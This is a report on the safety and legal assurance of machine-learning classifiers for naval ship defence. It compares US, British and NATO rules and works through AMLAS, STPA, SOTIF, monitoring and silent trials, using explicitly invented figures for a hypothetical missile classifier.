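JSP 936 adds to the existing safety rules, so a British ship defence with a learned component would also need a safety case under Defence Standard 00-056. The American manual is more specific about test data, and a British team could usefully copy its rule on hidden test sets. The British approach is stronger on the final decision, because the safety case has to justify the remaining risk. Under the American manual, a programme can measure everything required without anyone having to argue that the results are good enough, although MIL-STD-882E requires a named official to accept the risk.

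NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021. The one on reliability calls for each system to have a clearly defined use and to be tested for that use throughout its life. NATO does not approve its members' weapons, so each country decides what counts as enough testing. When allied ships share tracks, an American crew may not know what testing supports a label it receives from another country's frigate.

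New weapons also need a separate legal review. Article 36 of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires the states bound by it, including Britain, to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol, but Pentagon policy requires similar reviews, and a waiver of Directive 3000.09 cannot remove that requirement. Among other things, lawyers must judge whether forces can direct the weapon at a military target with reasonable accuracy in the surroundings where they intend to use it.

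For an automatic ship defence, that judgment depends heavily on test results. A gun that mistakes one harmless aircraft in a million for a missile may be lawful near an airway where one that mistakes one in a hundred is not. The law doesn't specify an acceptable error rate. If the tests included no harmless aircraft, the lawyer has little evidence for judging how often the gun would make this mistake. A review also covers the weapon only as it was when examined, so retraining can make the review out of date. A sensible rule would be to reopen it whenever an update changes how the system distinguishes civilian from military aircraft.

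| | United States | Britain | NATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who approves | DOT&E approves test plans; acquisition officials decide on production; three senior officials must also approve autonomous weapons that are not exempt | Officials responsible for AI and for safety, at a level that depends on the risk | Each member state |
| Main evidence | Hidden test data, trials of the complete system with its users, a plan for retesting | A safety case and evidence on five principles | Testing within a defined use |
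| Legal review | Required by Pentagon policy | Required by treaty | Left to members |
| What the public can read | The rules and general test findings | The rules | The principles |

The United States publishes more than Britain, which has no equivalent of DOT&E's annual reports on individual weapons. Neither country routinely publishes its legal reviews.

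## Making the safety argument for a learned component

The Pentagon's testing manual sets out what engineers should measure, but someone still has to argue that the results justify relying on the system aboard a ship. Few established rules exist for making that argument about a learned component. *Overview of Initiatives Suitable for Learning Assurance of AI-Based Military Products* (De Cacqueray, Ribas de Amaral and Capdevila Llompart) states that current regulations and standards do not cover the move from software built on written rules to software that learns from data. Researchers at the University of York have proposed AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method that produces a safety case for one learned component. Engineers need other methods to cover the rest of the ship.

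### A classifier that proposes "hostile missile"

Suppose a warship has a classifier that examines radar tracks and proposes the label "hostile missile" to an operator. Before anyone fires, the crew and the combat system check the track, mainly by using IFF and comparing the track with data from other sensors. All the figures for this ship are invented.

During one deployment, 5,000 harmless tracks come close enough for the classifier to assess, and it gets 0.1% of them wrong. That makes five wrong proposals. If the later checks miss 1% of these, the expected number of wrong engagements is

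5,000 × 0.1% × 1% = 0.05

If the IFF system has failed, the same checks might miss half of the wrong proposals:

5,000 × 0.1% × 50% = 2.5

The classifier is equally accurate in both cases, but the expected number of wrong engagements is fifty times higher. The chance of at least one rises from about 5% to 92%.

Even short IFF outages matter. If IFF is down for a tenth of the tracks, the expected number is 0.9 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 2.5, or about 0.3, and 85% of that comes from the periods without IFF. On USS Gettysburg, where Mode 5 failed an average of 11 times a day, a safety argument about the classifier alone would have left out most of the danger.

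### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work of making a safety argument for a learned component into six stages: scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment. Each stage produces evidence and part of the written argument. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) works through the stages for software that helps a driverless car detect stop signs.

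**Scope.** Engineers describe the ship, its surroundings and the classifier's role, and take a safety requirement from the analysis of the whole ship. Suppose the navy will accept 0.01 wrong engagements per deployment. The classifier can then make at most one wrong proposal per 5,000 harmless tracks when IFF is working, and one per 250,000 when it is down. The example classifier makes one in 1,000, so it fails both limits. Engineers might realistically improve it fivefold but would struggle to improve it 250-fold, so they would do better to stop using it when IFF fails. AMLAS does not test whether 0.01 was the right target, so the safety case for the whole ship has to justify it.

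Engineers next turn the safety requirement into something they can measure on a model. Paterson and colleagues require their detector to find a stop sign within 80 metres in 95% of video frames, to report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of frames, and to place signs within 1.2 metres of their true position. They then combine these into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90 in rain, fog, glare and other difficult conditions.

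The single score is a weak point because a good average can hide too many false signs. The 2021 guidance warns against relying on one measure, and Paterson and colleagues say engineers must show that the threshold satisfies all three original requirements. For the missile classifier, separate limits on wrong proposals and missed missiles would be easier to defend. But *Safe and Effective* (2025), a study by the Washington research institute CNAS, warns that technical scores may not match performance in operations.

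Under AMLAS, engineers check whether the data are relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. In the stop-sign example, the images come from Germany, so engineers have to remove signs that British roads do not have. Completeness is harder to achieve because the example lists six conditions with three or four levels each, which gives 1,728 combinations. The collected images include too little heavy rain, so the team adds synthetic ones.

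Accuracy depends on the people who label the data. Hawkins and colleagues cite an eye-disease study in which a model's errors fell by 30% when specialists settled their disagreements over labels instead of taking a majority vote. At sea, labellers can be certain about an aircraft that lands on the carrier, but they may never be able to confirm what a track was if it fades from the radar.

During training, developers keep a log of why they chose a type of model, its settings and its balance between false alarms and misses. They test candidate models on data they did not use for training. The log helps a reviewer find a bad decision, but it is weak evidence that the model is safe.

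**Verification.** People independent of the developers now test the chosen model on hidden data, which they collect to try to make it fail. For the missile classifier, they might include hundreds of friendly jets flying straight at the ship. The classifier could misclassify 5% of those jets but only 0.1% of ordinary traffic. The safety case needs both figures, because the hidden set contains far more hard cases than a patrol would encounter.

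Mathematical proof can supplement testing. Researchers have proved that a neural network that advises drones on avoiding collisions gives consistent alerts. But Paterson and colleagues write that such methods cannot yet handle the large networks in many industrial systems. The proofs can also be hard to interpret. Hawkins and colleagues point out that proving a small change in pixel values does not alter one answer reveals little about how the network performs in rain.

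The ship's computer may store the model's numbers less precisely than the developers' computer did, so engineers have to repeat tests on the real hardware. They also list the assumptions behind the safety argument, such as a working identification friend or foe (IFF) system, and arrange to monitor whether those assumptions hold at sea.

The system around a learned component must tolerate the errors that engineers expect the component to make. Hawkins and colleagues describe a pedestrian detector that is right in 80% of frames and takes the majority result from several frames. With five independent frames, the majority would be right 94% of the time. But five radar sweeps of one friendly jet are not independent, because the jet's speed and path hardly change between sweeps. A classifier that is wrong on one sweep will probably be wrong on all five.

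Real use can also reveal hazards that the designers missed. Paterson and colleagues report on software that helps diagnose prostate cancer and is in clinical trials and clinical use. After deployment, users found that it sometimes detected cancer correctly but marked too little of the tissue. The team reconsidered its original hazard analysis as a result. On a ship, the equivalent might be a correct missile warning attached to the wrong one of two neighbouring tracks.

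Teams have also applied AMLAS to wildfire alerts and to a system that brakes for pedestrians. These cases show that engineers can follow the method, but not that systems built this way have fewer accidents. Most of the cases concern supervised learning.

### Hazards when nothing has failed

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) starts from commands, whereas a fault tree starts from things that break or go wrong. The standard guide to STPA is the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018). Engineers name the losses they want to prevent, draw a diagram of who or what controls each part of the system, and ask when each command would be dangerous. They then look for reasons a person or component might give a dangerous command, and write requirements to prevent it.

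Thomas (2024) gives the example of a spacecraft whose legs vibrate as they unfold. The vibration triggers the touchdown signal, so the computer switches off the thrusters in mid-air. The craft crashes even though the sensor detected a real movement and the computer followed its program.

For the missile classifier, the command is the proposal itself:

| How the proposal could be unsafe | Example | Possible cause with no broken part |
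|---|---|---|
| It never appears | A missile reaches the ship unlabelled | The missile passes close to an airliner and the software joins their tracks |
| It is wrong | A friendly jet gets the label | The jet descends towards the carrier on a missile-like path |
| It comes at the wrong time | The label appears before the IFF reply | The classifier is faster than the IFF query |
| It lasts too long | The label stays after a friendly reply | The display updates only when the classifier runs again |

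STPA is also useful for finding loops. Suppose the ship sends a wrong label from its classifier over a data link, and a second ship adopts the label and sends it back. The operator then sees matching labels from two ships, although both came from the same classifier.

*STPA Primer* argues that STPA finds more causes than techniques based on component failure, including many that involve no failure. The ship accidents make this plausible. In 1988 the IFF box on USS Vincennes worked as designed, but it kept listening at a fixed distance as the airliner flew on. However, *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. STPA considers the worst case and does not estimate probabilities, so it would identify the failed IFF system but would not produce the figure of 2.5. *RL-STPA* (2026) adds that engineers must reinterpret STPA's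 steps when a trained neural network issues the commands.

Safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), a concept from the car industry covered by the standard ISO 21448, deals with harm from a system that works as designed but meets conditions it cannot handle. The Patriot battery that shot down a Tornado in 2003 is a good military example, because its computer correctly applied the written criteria to an aircraft they should have excluded.

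Engineers using SOTIF sort situations by whether they are dangerous and whether anyone knows about them. If a situation is known to be dangerous, they can redesign the system to handle it or forbid the system's use in it. They need varied trials to find unknown dangers, and can use the results to estimate how likely they are to meet a new kind of situation. If a trial records 200 unusual situations and 12 of them are each the only one of its kind, the chance that the next unusual situation will be of a new kind is about 12/200, or 6%. This estimate works only if later voyages resemble the trial, and it does not show how dangerous the new situation would be.

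*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) combines AMLAS and SOTIF in a safety case for the learned component of a pedestrian-braking system. By its count, AMLAS alone requires 34 pieces of evidence.

### Naval cameras and the Pentagon's framework

Thales, a defence manufacturer, has applied all three methods to naval cameras that use machine learning. Murali (2026), a product safety engineer at Thales UK, presented the work in April in *Evaluation of an assurance framework for naval electro-optic-based machine learning applications*. The framework uses AMLAS for the overall argument, STPA for hazards from malfunctions and SOTIF for unsuitable environments. The design also includes health monitoring and watchdogs. A watchdog can detect when a program such as the classifier has stopped responding, but not when the classifier gives a wrong answer with high confidence.

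Murali's framework requires stronger evidence the less control people have. The missile example supports this. Suppose operators who must approve each shot miss 1% of wrong proposals, while operators who have only a few seconds to veto a shot miss 20%. The expected number of wrong engagements rises from 0.05 to 1, so the classifier would have to make one-twentieth as many wrong proposals to keep the risk the same. The published summary of Murali's talk gives no error rates or trial results, so it is evidence that a manufacturer finds the combination practical, but not that it makes the cameras safer.

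In August, Thales (2026) advised British defence to pay less attention to the model and more to what surrounds it, including data, monitoring, human oversight and operating procedures. Thales sells such systems, so it has an interest in the advice, but the advice is sound. In the example, losing IFF multiplies the expected number of wrong engagements by fifty, while doubling the classifier's error rate would double it.

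Kapusta, Jin and colleagues (2025), from the Pentagon's AI office, the research organisation MITRE and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, present an approach for American defence AI in *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems*. It starts from the claim that, within its defined scope, the system will do its job without unacceptable risk for as long as it is in service. Developers divide this claim into smaller ones, collect evidence for each, and have the case reviewed and accepted. They then monitor the system and reassess it at intervals, after major changes and when unexpected risks appear.

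The framework covers security and law as well as safety, because separate reviews can miss a problem that spans more than one field. For example, a safety board might approve a robot's machinery without checking whether a deceptive image could make the robot move dangerously, while the security team tests only the ordinary software.

Requiring an accepted case would fill the gap left by the Pentagon's testing manual. But the framework specifies no acceptable level of risk or performance, and developers set the criteria others will use to judge their system. Kapusta and colleagues also acknowledge that programmes need more detail before they can use the framework.

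### Safeguards at sea, and their limits

Navies have not published measurements of how well the following safeguards work on a ship's classifier, so the figures continue the invented example.

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares each track with the training data and flags those that differ too much. Suppose 50 of the 5,000 harmless tracks are unfamiliar, and the detector flags 90% of them and 2% of the rest. It raises 45 useful flags and 99 unnecessary ones. If three of the five wrong proposals involve unfamiliar tracks, about 2.3 wrong proposals still go unflagged. The detector may miss a friendly jet with a silent IFF set because its track can resemble the training data. It may also flag a new enemy missile, so the flag should warn the operator instead of suppressing the proposal.

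Confidence scores can help if they are calibrated, which means that proposals with a score of 90% are right 90% of the time. But calibration depends on the mix of tracks. Suppose engineers calibrate the classifier on equal numbers of missiles and harmless aircraft. A score of 90% then means that the evidence favours a missile by nine to one. On a patrol where one track in 1,000 is a missile, the chance that the proposal is right is

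9 / (9 + 999) = 0.9%

Training on balanced data helps a model learn rare classes, but it can make the model's scores badly misleading at sea, where those classes are rare. Engineers can correct the scores for a realistic mix of classes, but the mix changes abruptly when a raid begins.

A simpler monitor, written as ordinary rules, could block a proposal if the track had recently given a valid IFF reply or was climbing along an air route. Suppose it blocks 80% of wrong proposals when IFF works but only 20% when IFF is down. The expected number of wrong engagements then falls from 0.05 to 0.01 with IFF working, and from 2.5 to 2 with IFF down. The monitor is less effective when wrong engagements are more likely because it relies on IFF, as the other checks do. A better rule would test IFF itself, for example by regularly querying the ship's own helicopter and warning the crew if no answer came.

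Restricting the classifier to suitable conditions deals with the same problem more directly. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a car that returns control to the driver when the light gets too dim. Switching off the classifier whenever IFF failed would remove about 85% of the wrong engagements expected from its proposals. The crew would then have to identify tracks alone, and Gettysburg's crew shot down a friendly jet with no classifier known to have been involved. The safety case should therefore compare the restricted system with an unaided crew under the same conditions.

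Commanders need to know a learned component's limits before they sail. In *Assurance in Context and Rigor for Employment of Autonomous Systems* (2024), Lange, Coronado and colleagues at a US Navy laboratory turn AMLAS into questions for a commander, such as whether the operating area resembles the training data, how it differs, and whether the developers worked rigorously enough for the mission.

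In a silent trial, or shadow deployment, the classifier runs on live data beside the existing system, but the crew does not see its proposals. Engineers later compare the proposals with what each aircraft turned out to be. This tests the classifier on a realistic mix of traffic without endangering anyone. To support a limit of one wrong proposal in 5,000 with 95% confidence, the trial needs about 15,000 harmless tracks without an error, or three deployments at 5,000 tracks each. A limit of one in 250,000 would take 150 deployments.

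A silent trial includes few real missiles, so it provides little evidence about missed threats. It also cannot show how the crew will react to the system's proposals. If operators come to trust the proposals and fail to reject 5% of the wrong ones instead of 1%, the expected number of wrong engagements rises from 0.05 to 0.25.

A learned component has to be retested after each update. AMLAS applies its deployment stage to new versions as well as the first. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023), written for the US Air Force, calls for testing retrained models under both old and new conditions. A new silent trial of 15,000 tracks would occupy three ships for a whole deployment, so a navy that wants frequent updates will have to rely mostly on replaying old recordings.

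### Claims too rare to test

Many of these safeguards reduce the probability of a wrong engagement but do not make that probability easier to measure. *AssuranceOps* (2026), by the ship certification company DNV, warns that routine monitoring of model releases is not enough where failures have serious consequences. Even a long trial may contain no wrong engagements, and a short perfect record proves little, as with missile firings.

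The usual approach is to divide the safety claim into parts that testers can measure. Suppose a silent trial finds five wrong proposals in 5,000 harmless tracks. With 95% confidence, the true rate is below about 0.21%. Testers then show crews 300 staged wrong proposals, and the crews reject them all, which puts the rate of missed errors below 1%. Multiplying the two limits gives about two wrong engagements in 100,000 harmless tracks. Testing that figure directly would take more than 140,000 harmless tracks without a wrong engagement.

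The saving depends on crews catching real mistakes as often as staged ones, and they may not. Staged mistakes can be easier to spot, because a real track that confuses the classifier may confuse people for the same reason. If crews catch 99% of staged mistakes but only 80% of real ones, the expected number of wrong engagements per deployment is 1, not 0.05. Testers can reduce this error by showing crews the classifier's actual mistakes from the silent trial, with IFF both working and disconnected. Dividing the claim is still the best available approach, provided the safety case states how the parts might fail together.

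### When the author wants approval

The people who write a safety case usually want the system to enter service. The inquiry into the Nimrod crash showed how this can turn the work into a search for supporting evidence. AMLAS does not remove that incentive. A team could complete every stage and still choose easy data or a generous threshold.

Independent review is the most direct remedy. Hawkins and colleagues recommend more independence for more critical models, up to using a separate organisation for verification. The reviewers' job is easier if the authors have to state the main doubt about each claim and what would make them withdraw it:

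| Claim about the example | Evidence | Main doubt | Response if the claim fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| At most 0.21% of harmless tracks get a wrong proposal | 5 errors in 5,000 tracks during a silent trial | Traffic may differ in another region | Withdraw the classifier after 10 errors in 5,000 tracks |
| Crews miss at most 1% of wrong proposals while IFF works | 300 staged errors, all rejected | Real errors may be more convincing | Suspend proposals if a crew accepts a wrong one, even without firing |
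| Proposals stop when IFF fails | Tests that disconnect IFF | IFF may fail only partly | Suspend proposals if a failure goes unnoticed |
| The classifier detects the missiles it is meant to detect | Target firings and simulation | The enemy may have a new missile | Warn crews and restrict use if it misses one |

Withdrawal criteria work best when they respond to early signs such as classification errors, because a navy that waited for a wrong engagement would act only after the harm was done. If the classifier's true error rate stays at 0.1%, it will reach the limit of 10 errors in 5,000 tracks by chance in about 3% of deployments. If the rate triples, it will reach the limit in 93%.

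The criterion for missed missiles is much weaker, because a ship may go years without facing one. Withdrawing a classifier also has a drawback during a war, when a captain may prefer a flawed one to none. The navy should therefore decide in advance who can overrule a criterion and for how long, and require that person to record the reason.
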